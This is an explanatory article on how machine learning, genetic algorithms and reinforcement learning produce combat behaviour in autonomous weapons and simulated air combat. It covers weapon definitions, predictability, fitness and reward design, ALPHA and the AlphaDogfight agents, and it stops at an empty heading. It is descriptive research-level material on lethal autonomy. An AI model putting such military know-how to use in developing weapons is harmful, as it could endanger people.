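# Genetic algorithms and machine learning in autonomous weapons: how they shape behaviour and why it is hard to predict

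## What makes a weapon autonomous, and what does it mean to predict its behaviour?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, and many of those in service run on fairly simple rules that engineers wrote by hand. In newer and experimental systems, some of the behaviour may come from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program does well on examples or in a simulator. It may also come from a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and breeds the next population from the better ones. With both methods, people specify what counts as success, and an automatic process determines that part of the weapon's behaviour.

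This is one reason it can be hard to predict what such a weapon will do. Some of the difficulty exists even in weapons that contain no learning, so it helps to start with those.

### Selecting and attacking

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, has long focused on selecting and attacking targets, which it calls a weapon's "critical functions". The phrase is in the subtitle of the report on its *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). A drone that flies itself to a map reference has autonomy, but not in a critical function.

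The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages one or more targets without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon uses force when its sensor readings of heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals match a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The technology can be crude and need not involve AI, so mines qualify. So do certain loitering munitions (which circle over an area until a target appears), the close-in weapons that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, and the active protection systems that do the same for armoured vehicles, at least in some of their modes. Autonomous navigation alone does not qualify a weapon, nor does "locking on" to a target that someone has already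 defined.

The American definition looks nearly the same. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version used "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) drew attention to the missing word. The change seems to matter little, since the directive defines an operator as a person. Under both definitions, a weapon is still autonomous if a human supervisor can stop it.

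The definitions differ on borderline cases. The directive does not apply to mines, which the ICRC treats as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. The directive also has a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon system, which is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator who sends a missile against a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a specific target group. A model of tank does not count as such a group, so if the operator sends the missile to find any tank of a particular model, the missile selects the target.

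The Department of Defense counts homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker has only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. The category thus depends partly on how people use the missile, so two missiles with identical seekers and software could be classified differently.

These definitions are not settled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that, so the 2023 wording may change.

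Armed forces use autonomous weapons more narrowly than either definition would allow. According to the ICRC, they typically use them only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening.

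### Where the behaviour comes from

An engineer could directly write the rule for a ship's gun that defends against incoming missiles: fire if an object is approaching faster than some speed and is closer than some distance. Someone chose each threshold, and another engineer can read the rule and ask them why. This is still true of long lists of such rules, even though the rules interact in ways their authors missed.

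Machine learning replaces the thresholds with parameters that no person chose. The usual vehicle is a neural network, which is a long formula with many adjustable numbers in it. The network takes in a list of numbers *x*, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and puts the sums through a simple fixed function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero:

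h = max(0, Wx + b)

Here W and b are the layer's parameters, and h is what it passes to the next layer. The last layer's numbers are the network's output, which might be scores for "tank" and "truck", or commands to a drone's motors. The whole network is a function f with parameters θ (all the Ws and bs together), and its output is f_θ(x).

Training means choosing θ, and for that the developers need an objective, a formula that says how good a given θ is. With labelled examples the objective is usually an average error:

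L(θ) = (1/n) × the sum over all n examples of error(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the correct label for example xᵢ. The training program works out in which direction a small change of θ would reduce L fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats this a very large number of times.

A system can also learn from a reward instead of labels, which is called reinforcement learning. Developers train a policy, the rule or network that maps what the system senses to what it does. The policy acts in a simulator, which returns a numerical reward at each step, and training adjusts θ to increase the expected total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. The developers write the simulator, the reward and the training program, and training produces the manoeuvres.

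Evolutionary search, of which the genetic algorithm is the best-known kind, requires only a score for each candidate, calculated by a formula called the fitness function, and some way to recombine and alter candidates. It does not require knowing which small change would improve a candidate, so it can work on things that cannot be adjusted continuously, such as a list of if–then rules, as well as on the parameters of a neural network.

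Where a weapon's behaviour came from doesn't determine how easy it is to inspect. A genetic algorithm can return three short rules that anyone can read, though nobody wrote them and the only reason anyone can give for them is that they scored well. Hand-written software can be so long that no single person has read all of it. One weapon can also combine behaviour from different sources, such as a learned classifier (a model that assigns labels such as "tank" to sensor data), a flight policy developed in a simulator, and a hand-written rule that blocks firing outside a box on the map.

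### Frozen systems and systems that keep learning

Deployment comes after training, when people put the trained system to use. For weapons, the US Department of Defense calls this fielding, a term it reserves for operational use as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. An aircraft that has flown under a learned policy only on a test range has not been fielded.

In the simplest case, the developers freeze θ before deployment, so the deployed weapon uses the same function f_θ that they tested. A frozen system may still act differently late in a mission than early on, even though its mapping from inputs to actions stays the same, because many programs keep a memory of past sensor readings and use it as an input.

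The other case is on-line learning, in which the parameters or rules keep changing during use. The operating function can then differ from the tested one, depending on what the system has encountered since testing. The ICRC uses such weapons, whose functioning can change through machine learning after activation, as its example of opaque weapons whose output a user may be unable to understand, predict or explain.

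A middle course is to update a system between missions. The American directive provides for something like this. It calls for tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data, and for new tests of any changes made after the initial operational tests. For prediction, it matters most whether anyone re-tests the system between a change and its next use, which is at least possible with updates between missions but mostly impossible when the system learns during one.

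### Four properties that people confuse

A system is deterministic if the same inputs, from the same starting state, always produce the same action. Its reliability is how often it performs as intended under stated conditions. Predictability is how well a person can say in advance what the system will do in given circumstances. Understandability is how well a person can tell why the system acts as it does.

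Discussions of military AI often treat predictability, reliability and understandability as the same thing. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), deals with the two that involve people, predictability and understandability. In Holland Michel's plain version, AI should do what we expect and should do it for intelligible reasons. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, said there was still significant ambiguity about what either word meant for an intelligent system. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, lists predictability, reliability and understandability as separate dimensions, along with explainability and interpretability.

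Suppose a loitering munition gives every object it passes over a score between 0 and 1 for resemblance to a missile launcher, and attacks the first object that scores 0.90 or more. Its parameters are fixed and nothing in its software is random, so it is deterministic.

An operator who launches the munition over a hundred square kilometres of countryside can't predict which object it will attack, its most important action, even though the system is fully deterministic. The complete source code would not help much. It gives the action for any set of sensor readings, but the readings don't exist yet. They depend on which vehicles are out that day, where the wind pushes the munition, and which side it approaches from. A truck might score 0.89 from the north and 0.91 from the east.

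Suppose the munition's classifier was tested on 1,000 objects and classified 970 correctly, an error rate of 3 per cent. Over 100 further objects drawn from the same mix, the expected number of errors is 3, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Someone planning for a hundred encounters can therefore predict with good confidence that the classifier will make at least one error, but can say only that it has about a 3 per cent chance of misclassifying the next object.

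The 3 per cent error rate also depends on what the test contained. The classifier is deterministic, so it doesn't fail at random on 3 per cent of objects. Suppose that all 30 errors were buses parked under trees, and that the test contained exactly 30 such buses. Then the classifier is wrong about every bus under a tree and right about everything else, and its error rate is just the share of those buses in the test. In a town where they make up a third of the objects, the same classifier with the same parameters would be wrong a third of the time. A reliability figure applies only under stated conditions, and people who quote the figure tend to omit them.

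Understanding how a weapon works is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting what it will do. A pressure mine is about as understandable as a weapon can be, but no one who lays it can say who will step on it or when. An operator who has watched a neural network label the same vehicles on the same range a thousand times can predict its next label there very well without knowing why it gives that label. A weapon that behaves partly at random can also be predictable in some respects. If a munition picks its search path at random but always comes down after thirty minutes, its operator can still predict when it will come down.

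### Predictable to whom, about what, and how far ahead?

Because of cases like these, people who work on military AI often divide predictability into a technical and an operational kind. Technical predictability is the extent to which a system will perform a task as consistently and as well as it did in testing. Operational predictability is the extent to which the person using it can anticipate the individual actions it will take on a particular occasion. Better engineering improves technical predictability but may do little for operational predictability, since the reason for sending an autonomous system somewhere is often that nobody knows exactly what is there. Even if the invented munition had a flawless classifier, its operator still could not say which vehicle it would hit.

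People can improve operational predictability without changing the machine by restricting where and when they use it. The ICRC describes roughly this approach in present practice. A warship's gun pointed at a patch of sky where almost nothing else moves as fast as a missile receives far fewer kinds of input than the same software would over a town. Whether a weapon is predictable therefore depends on its surroundings and on who is asking.

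A deterministic weapon is perfectly predictable after the fact to an engineer with the recorded sensor data, who can replay an engagement and get the same result every time. The operator doesn't have this data at launch, because the weapon has yet to record it. Designers also have a reason to make the weapon's behaviour less regular than its operators might want, because the enemy is trying to predict it too.

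People also differ on what they want to predict, which might be the exact object the weapon will strike, the type of object, the number of errors over a whole campaign, or only the limits on where and when it will act. The Department of Defense requires that a weapon complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and that it otherwise break off or return to the operator for more input. A weapon can meet this requirement even if no one can predict which target it will choose inside the area. The ICRC asks for more, arguing that because the user cannot know which strike will happen, the commander must assess beforehand whether each possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Part of the debate over meaningful human control, a contested standard for human involvement in the use of force, is how much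 of this a person must be able to foresee.

Behaviour is also harder to predict over longer periods. The supervisor of a ship's gun needs to look only a few seconds ahead, with the radar picture already on the screen. Whoever launches a munition that will search for six hours has to foresee six hours of traffic, weather and enemy movement. In terms of f_θ(x), the person launching a frozen weapon is uncertain about *x*, and that uncertainty grows with every hour of flight. If the weapon also learns during the flight, θ changes too, and the test results may no longer describe the function on board.

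## How can a genetic algorithm produce combat behaviour?

Before a genetic algorithm can breed combat behaviours, developers must encode each one in a form that a program can cut up and recombine, such as a string of symbols. The program then usually scores each candidate's fitness from the outcome of one or more simulated fights. It breeds new generations until it reaches a set number of them or the scores stop improving.

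### One generation by hand

Suppose a simulated aircraft faces one opponent and can sense only whether the opponent is in front or behind, and whether the range is short, medium or long. In each of these six situations, the aircraft turns either towards the opponent (1) or away (0), so six bits describe its complete behaviour. The first three bits cover an opponent in front at short, medium and long range, and the last three cover an opponent behind at the same ranges. With the string 110110, the aircraft turns towards the opponent at short or medium range and away at long range, whether the opponent is in front or behind.

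The program starts with four random strings and runs each in the simulator. The scores here are made up:

| Candidate | Encoding | Fitness | Chance of selection per draw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 010001 | 2 | 10% |
| B | 100011 | 5 | 25% |
| C | 110110 | 8 | 40% |
| D | 010100 | 5 | 25% |

In this version of selection, a candidate's chance of being chosen is its fitness divided by the total fitness. The total is 20, so C's chance is 8/20, or 40 per cent.

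The program now draws four parents, and it may draw the same candidate more than once. Suppose it draws C, B, C and D. Candidate A drops out. Its chance of being missed in all four draws was 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. C could also have dropped out, with a chance of 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent.

Next comes crossover. The program pairs the parents, cuts both strings at a random place and swaps the ends:

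- C (1101-10) and B (1000-11), cut after the fourth bit, give 110111 and 100010.
- C (11-0110) and D (01-0100), cut after the second bit, give 110100 and 010110.

All four original candidates have a 0 in third place, so they all turn away from an opponent in front at long range. Crossover only recombines the parents' bits, so it could never put a 1 there. Mutation can introduce one because it flips each bit with some small probability. Here it flips the third bit of 110100, which becomes 111100.

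The new generation is 110111, 100010, 111100 and 010110. All four behaviours are new, so the program sends them back to the simulator to be scored. A child of two good parents can be bad, because half of one plan may not work with half of another. The best candidate so far, C, has also been lost. Many versions of the algorithm prevent this by copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism.

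Six bits allow only 64 possible behaviours, so a computer could test them all. The algorithm is useful when there are far more, such as the roughly 10¹⁸ that 60 bits allow, because it samples a tiny fraction of them and concentrates on the regions that have scored well.

The toy example shows some of the reasons evolved behaviour is hard to predict. B and D both score 5 but do opposite things in five of the six situations, so a developer can infer little about a candidate's behaviour from its score alone. Different random draws could also have led to a different result. A developer who knows the fitness function exactly can expect scores to rise over the generations, but usually can't predict which behaviour the search will produce.

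### What can evolve

Bit strings are the simplest case, but early researchers often evolved if–then rules inside a learning classifier system. "Classifier" here is an old name for a single if–then rule, not a program that labels sensor data. *Projective simulation for classical learning agents* (2013) describes the usual cycle, in which the program finds every rule that matches the current situation and chooses an action according to the payoffs those rules predict. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the individual rules that fired, and a genetic algorithm evolves the whole set. Brownlee, in *Learning Classifier System*, distinguishes the Pittsburgh style, in which each candidate is a complete set of rules, from the Michigan style, in which each candidate is one rule and the whole population controls the behaviour.

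Scoring single rules is difficult because a simulated battle has one outcome and hundreds of rules may have contributed to it. Harrison, Worden and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive Artificial Enemy for Embedded Simulation*, addressed this by keeping a money balance for each rule. They worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin on a simulated enemy that adapts to the student it trains. In their system, a rule pays for messages posted by other rules, and earns money when another rule buys its message or when an action brings a reward. Over many repetitions, a reward at the end of a chain of rules passes back to the earlier rules that led to it, while taxes reduce the balances of rules that contribute nothing. The genetic algorithm then uses each rule's balance as its fitness. The developers programmed rewards and punishments but no missions. They wrote that many behaviours in a system with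 so many interacting, adapting parts "may defy prediction", and gave this as a reason for simulating it.

Fuzzy rules treat categories such as "far" as matters of degree. An opponent might count as "far" to degree 0.7 and as "medium" to degree 0.3, and the rules for both categories then contribute to the output in proportion. Evolution can change both the boundaries of the categories and what the rules do.

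A behaviour tree is a branching diagram of checks and actions that computer game designers use to control characters. The program works through the branches to find the next action. Crossover swaps whole branches between two trees, and mutation replaces a branch with a random new one. This form of evolutionary search is called genetic programming.

Neuroevolution means evolving the parameters of a neural network. Defence researchers, including Koopmanschap, Hoogendoorn and Roessingh (2015) in *Tailoring a Cognitive Model for Situation Awareness using Machine Learning*, have used it for the simulated opponents that fighter pilots train against. FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, needed up to 44 hours of computing to evolve suitable air-combat behaviour, equivalent to 92 days of simulated flight. This was too slow, even at about fifty hours of simulated flight per hour of computing.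 FFI found that its training simulator could not run fast and give reliable data at the same time, and concluded that machine learning needed a simpler, faster one. A simpler simulator allows more generations but probably resembles real air combat less.

### Fighter manoeuvres for the X-31

Some of the earliest work on evolved air combat concerned the Rockwell X-31, an experimental fighter. It directed its engine exhaust to stay under control at very high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), beyond the point where a wing stalls. *April 29, 1993*, a history page, records that the X-31 made the first 180-degree turn beyond the stall point on that date, within a radius of 475 feet. Pilots had little experience of fighting in such an aircraft, so it was a natural subject for an automatic search.

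In the 1990s Robert Smith, Bruce Dike and their collaborators used a learning classifier system to evolve rules for a simulated X-31 in one-against-one combat. They report in *Classifier systems in combat* (2000) that the resulting manoeuvres let the X-31 exploit its post-stall abilities against a conventional fighter. Test pilots judged the results favourably but pointed out that the opponent always followed the same strategy. A tactic that beats such an opponent may depend on a habit that a human enemy might not share.

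Smith and colleagues responded by letting both aircraft learn. Both sides developed strategies that the researchers found interesting, but the results became hard to evaluate because of what biologists call the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Suppose each side wins half of its fights at the start and still wins half after 200 generations. Both may have improved a great deal, or they may be cycling through the same tactics, as in rock–paper–scissors, with each tactic beating the previous one but losing to an older one. The win rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. The researchers could measure progress against a fixed set of opponents, but then the test pilots' objection would apply again.

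The project aimed to discover new tactics, and nobody intended the rules to control an aircraft in flight. This makes the unpredictability much less of a problem, because a test pilot can look at a strange manoeuvre and throw it away. A search that returned only what its developers expected would be useless for finding new tactics.

### ALPHA

ALPHA controls a group of simulated aircraft, including when they fire. The company Psibernetix began developing it with the US Air Force Research Laboratory in May 2015. In *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, Ernest, Cohen and four co-authors (2016) call it a simulation tool whose main purpose at that stage was to give pilots a capable enemy to train against. They also hoped it would lead to unmanned aircraft fighting alongside manned ones.

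In the published scenario, ALPHA controls four red fighters against two blue ones. All six aircraft have the same flight performance, but blue has longer-range missiles, more missiles per aircraft, and support from a radar plane with coverage in every direction. ALPHA relies on the sensors of its own aircraft and is not given the number of enemies. It uses more than 150 inputs, such as positions, speeds, estimated missile ranges and the number of shots the enemy has fired.

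A single fuzzy system would need too many rules, because a standard one has a rule for every combination of input categories. With only three categories per input, 150 inputs would need 3¹⁵⁰ rules, or about 4 × 10⁷¹. ALPHA therefore uses a tree of small fuzzy systems, each of which handles a narrower part of the problem and passes its output on. For example, with six inputs and three categories each, one big system needs 3⁶ = 729 rules. Three systems with two inputs each need 9 rules apiece, and a fourth that combines their three outputs needs 27, for a total of 54. However, a rule in one branch cannot take account of details that only another branch receives. Ernest and Cohen acknowledge this risk and say that good design can minimise it.

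ALPHA's tree has branches for high-level tactics, firing, evasion, situational awareness, and "defensiveness". The defensiveness branch estimates how much each enemy threatens each aircraft, from 0 to 100 per cent. It combines distance and altitude into an effective range, then combines that with the enemy's bearing and rate of turn. Other branches use the result to plan evasive manoeuvres and adjust tactics.

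The same quantity appears in the fitness function. Ernest and Cohen reasoned that rewarding kills and penalising misses and losses would produce a competent controller, but would not distinguish a safe victory from one in which the enemy very nearly got its shots off. So the training program also subtracts the defensiveness of every red aircraft throughout the fight. In outline:

F = (credit for kills) − (penalties for misses and losses) − Σₜ Σᵢ dᵢ(t)

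where dᵢ(t) is the defensiveness of aircraft i at time t. The last term grows for as long as anyone is in danger, so it favours controllers that win quickly as well as safely. It also means that the score and the controller share one idea of danger. If the measure overlooked some kind of threat, a controller that ignored the threat would lose no points until it lost an aircraft, which is a small example of how flawed fitness functions cause trouble.

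The best-described tactic is a decoy followed by an attack from the flank. The two outer red aircraft approach at wide angles from opposite sides while the two in the middle hang back. One of the outer aircraft fires a missile that is not expected to hit, at a moment when the blue fighters can survive only by turning away from it. This cuts off their best escape from the other outer aircraft, which then fires two missiles meant to kill. Its launch computer calculates that the target could easily evade them, because it doesn't account for the first missile. Someone watching only one of the outer aircraft could easily misread the tactic, because the first shot looks wasted and the later ones look premature unless they are seen together.

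ALPHA's behaviour can also change during a mission. If the enemy keeps defeating its missiles, ALPHA adjusts the range at which it fires. If its initial estimate of the enemy's missiles proves wrong, it adjusts how defensively it behaves. The developers planned more on-line learning.

ALPHA is weaker evidence about genetic algorithms than its fame might suggest, because Psibernetix trained it with its own system, EVE, instead of a standard genetic algorithm. EVE is a genetic fuzzy tree built to create and improve other genetic fuzzy trees. It still follows the basic loop of a genetic algorithm. It creates a population of ALPHA controllers, measures how each performs in its own copy of the simulator, and uses the results to create a new population. The controllers first fought an opponent program the laboratory had inherited, and later fought frozen versions of ALPHA.

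People also contributed some of the tactics. Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel and instructor in enemy tactics, noted that both sides often took heavy losses, whether the first generation of ALPHA won or lost. Psibernetix then worked with him on tactics to make up for red's weaker missiles and exploit its numbers. Ernest and Cohen credit the final performance to EVE's training, the lessons of expert pilots and adjustments after trials against people. They do not say how much each contributed, so it is unclear how much of the decoy tactic came from the search.

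Lee could easily beat the laboratory's earlier program, but after repeated attempts against the mature ALPHA he had not scored a kill, and it shot him down every time. He also gave an assessment that became famous, calling it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen. Lee is one of the paper's six authors, and the paper gives neither the number of fights nor results for other named pilots. It leaves formal results to later publications. Human opponents did not fly from a cockpit but controlled two aircraft through an interface built by Psibernetix, which gave them what the paper calls a "modest, but reasonable" amount of control.

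The local radio station WVXU reported that ALPHA had beaten the Air Force. In the same report, Ernest called it "just a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem", which seems about right. A program also doesn't need evolution to beat trained people in a simulator. The 1979 NASA report *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations* found that two versions of a program with hand-written manoeuvring logic "competed extremely well" against highly trained American pilots. ALPHA faced a different task, with several aircraft firing at long range, but Lee's defeats alone can't show that the evolved part was responsible.

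### Evolved state machines and behaviour trees

Martin Masek and colleagues at Edith Cowan University in Australia, some of them working with defence researchers, set out to discover new tactics. Their experiments also show more clearly which parts people wrote and which parts evolved.

*Discovering emergent agent behaviour with evolutionary finite state machines* (Masek, Lam and colleagues, 2018) studies close-range air combat between two aircraft. A finite state machine is a controller that is always in one of a few states, such as "fly level" or "turn left and climb", and switches between them when certain conditions hold. The researchers wrote the states and used a genetic algorithm to find the conditions for switching. Each switch has a lower and an upper limit for the opponent's relative position, velocity and acceleration in each of three directions, which makes 18 numbers. A machine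 with four states has 4 × 3 = 12 possible switches and so 216 numbers to evolve, while one with seven states has 756.

The fitness function scored a candidate's position without specifying a manoeuvre. Each simulated second, a candidate earned a point for each of five conditions it met, such as having the opponent ahead, being behind the opponent's tail, and flying at a similar height and speed. Against an opponent that flew straight, the four-state machine evolved a textbook manoeuvre for getting behind another aircraft. Its states came from that manoeuvre, so this was a fairly modest result. Against an opponent that flew the textbook manoeuvre itself, the machine waited for the other aircraft to turn away and then followed it.

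Facing an opponent that had itself evolved, the seven-state machine drew the other aircraft into a turn and then looped round behind it. The four-state machine did not find this tactic, and the researchers hadn't built it in. The seven-state machine had only basic actions to work with, and giving the search less human knowledge made room for the new tactic. When the conditions for several switches held at once, the machine chose among them at random, so even someone who knew all 756 of its numbers could not always predict its next move.

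For *Evolving behaviour trees for automated discovery of novel combat strategy* (2019), the group moved to a simple strategy game with units on a grid. The building blocks were four actions (attack the nearest enemy, attack the nearest base, move towards the nearest ally, wait), three yes-or-no checks, and two ways of combining them. The fitness function was

fitness = blueHP − redHP + maxHP

where HP stands for "hit points", the amount of damage a side's units can still take, and maxHP is the larger side's starting total, which keeps the score from going negative. The formula contains nothing about teamwork or cover. In an open-field scenario, one slow, sturdy blue unit and one fragile unit that could shoot from a distance faced five red ones. The evolved trees first avoided the red units and destroyed their base. Then the fragile unit stood near a wall and fired while the sturdy one moved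 about in front of it as a shield and a distraction. The sturdy unit did best when it didn't attack at all.

The researchers ran the search twelve times on this scenario, with different rates of crossover and mutation. Eight runs produced a tree that won, and four produced a tree that reached a stalemate. All twelve used the same fitness function and scenario, so nobody could have predicted a particular run's result from those two alone. In a scenario with a narrow passage, all twelve runs won, typically by blocking the passage with the sturdy unit. In a larger urban scenario, the evolved trees kept out of reach of enemy snipers and mostly took a safer route round them. The group later tried a still larger map with a river and three crossings, where six runs produced two wins, a draw and three losses.

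Masek and colleagues chose the open field and the narrow passage because the best tactic in each was already known. Their success there shows that the search can find good coordinated behaviour from a score alone, but it is weaker evidence that the search finds tactics that would surprise a soldier. Each red unit also followed a fixed rule, attacking the nearest blue unit it could reach, so the test pilots' objection to the X-31 work applies here too.

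A behaviour tree can be easier to inspect than a neural network because a person can trace which checks led to an action. But the behaviour that evolves still depends heavily on the simulator. Masek, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A genetic programming framework for novel behaviour discovery in air combat scenarios*, evolved trees for combat beyond visual range and found that distinct strategies emerged when they modelled the effects of electronic warfare, such as jamming. The people who choose what the simulator includes therefore help determine the tactics, possibly without knowing it.

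### Has anyone fielded evolved behaviour?

The X-31 rules, ALPHA, and the state machines and behaviour trees were all tested in simulators. More recent work also relies on simulation. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) reports better win rates than existing methods in simulation and leaves the transfer to real aircraft for future work.

None of these works names a fielded weapon that runs evolved behaviour or reports a flight test of one. On this evidence, there is no publicly known example. One could still exist, since armed forces seldom explain how they produced a weapon's software. Real aircraft have flown using learned behaviour, including in a test that Aerospace Manufacturing and Design describes, but the agents in that test came from reinforcement learning.

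Evolved tactics could also reach a weapon indirectly. If a genetic algorithm found a useful manoeuvre, an engineer could rewrite it by hand for an aircraft's software. The fielded code would then consist of hand-written rules, and someone reading it could not tell that the manoeuvre had evolved.

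## How does reinforcement learning train a system to fly and fight?

Reinforcement learning has taken air-combat research further than evolutionary search has. Policies trained this way beat fighter pilots in a simulator and later flew real fighters with a pilot on board. A genetic algorithm usually gives each candidate one score for a whole fight, while reinforcement learning adjusts a single policy using feedback from many moments within the fight.

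### Observation, action, reward

Training runs in a loop. The simulator gives the policy an observation, which is a list of numbers such as the aircraft's speed and the opponent's position. The policy returns an action, such as a movement of the control surfaces. The simulator calculates where everything moves and returns a reward and the next observation. Researchers call the policy an agent and one complete fight an episode.

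A good action may pay off only later. A hard turn costs speed now and might lead to a shot ten seconds afterwards. Training therefore maximises the return, which also counts future rewards. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat*, write the return from step k as

G_k = r_{k+1} + γ r_{k+2} + γ² r_{k+3} + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps further on counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent of its value. If the policy acts ten times a second, those 100 steps take ten seconds. If it acts fifty times a second, ten seconds is 500 steps, and the reward counts for less than 1 per cent, so training almost ignores it.

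Changing the discount factor can steer the learned behaviour towards different principles of war, such as mass, which means concentrating one's forces. Boron and Darken found this in an experiment with small simulated battles, which *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes.

The training program also has to work out which actions deserve credit for a good return. Harrison and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by giving each rule a money balance. Many reinforcement learning programs instead train a second network, the critic, to estimate V(s), the return to expect from situation s. After an action leads from s to a new situation s′ with reward r, the program calculates

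δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic predicted a return of 10, the aircraft turned and earned a reward of 1, and the critic estimates the value of the new situation at 12. With γ = 0.99, δ is 1 + 11.88 − 10 = 2.88. The turn went better than predicted, so the program adjusts the policy to make that turn more likely in similar situations. During training, the policy usually assigns a probability to each action and picks one at random according to those probabilities, because the program can't learn the value of a manoeuvre it never tries.

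### The AlphaDogfight agents

In 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gun fights. Heron Systems won. Goecks and colleagues report that its agent beat an experienced Air Force pilot, who was flying in a virtual-reality simulator, 5–0.

Lockheed Martin's entry finished second and separately beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course by the same score. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes this agent in enough detail to show which parts people designed.

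The simulator gave the agent its opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor noise. Fifty times a second the agent set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. It had no trigger. The simulator deducted health from an aircraft whenever it was inside a narrow cone in front of the other's nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

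D = (3000 − d) / 2500

which is 1 at 500 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. With only one other aircraft in the sky, the agent had no target to select, and the simulator did the shooting. The 5–0 results are therefore evidence about learned manoeuvring, under perfect information, and say little about the critical functions.

An untrained agent almost never points its nose at the opponent from the right distance, so it would almost never earn a reward based on damage alone. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, describe as adding rewards that make a problem easier to learn. Pope and colleagues added rewards for pointing at the opponent, getting behind it and closing in from there, and penalties for exposure to its gun and for flying too low.

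They combined these terms differently to train three policies. The "control zone" policy was rewarded for holding a position behind the opponent from which the opponent could not easily shake it off. For the two "shooter" policies, the developers replaced the position term with one that depended only on where the agent's nose pointed. These policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The "aggressive" shooter also earned more for close-range shots. It took the most damaging shots even when they exposed it to a counter-manoeuvre, while the "conservative" shooter manoeuvred to stay in a scoring position even if it scored little.

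The developers then froze all three and trained a fourth policy, the selector, to choose ten times a second which of them should fly. Each of the three had already learned to stay above the minimum altitude, but Pope and colleagues also put an altitude penalty into the selector's reward. Risky switching between the policies could still take the aircraft too low, and testing each policy separately would not have revealed that problem.

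A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched playbacks of the trained policies, and the team revised the reward functions in response. People influenced the behaviour mainly by changing a formula, retraining and watching the result. Training one of the three policies to its best performance could take up to a month. The selector also used the three policies in very different proportions depending on its opponent, so someone who had only watched it fight a randomly moving opponent would have had a poor idea of how it fought a copy of itself.

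When Pope and colleagues ran the same networks on a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The system made fifty decisions a second, and these differences compounded until some wins became losses and vice versa. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, so during training they cut the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two. A policy that looks deterministic on the developers' machines may therefore behave differently on others, even with every parameter unchanged.

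### Choosing the opponents

An agent learns to beat the opponents it meets in training, so the developers' choice of opponents matters as much as the reward. Lockheed Martin's agent first trained against easy scripted opponents. Once it won more often than it lost, it faced harder ones, including earlier versions of itself and programs that imitated rival teams' agents. It trained against thirty opponents in addition to self-play, and the training program matched it more often with those it struggled to beat.

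In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of its own policy, so its opponent improves as it does and developers do not have to write a good opponent by hand. The risk is that each side may keep adapting to the other's latest habit without getting better in general, a problem Smith and colleagues encountered when both of their simulated fighters learned.

Developers therefore often keep a pool of old versions of the agent. Chai and colleagues train each new generation to beat the whole pool, then add it to the pool. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2023) describes training in five levels. The opponents stand still at the first level, move at random at the second and follow a script at the third. At the fourth level the agent fights the policy learned at the third, and at the fifth a mixture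 of policies from all the earlier levels.

A pool makes the opponents more varied, but all its members were trained in the same simulator, usually with similar rewards. If none of them used a particular tactic, the agent has had no practice against it.

### A hybrid of evolution and reinforcement learning

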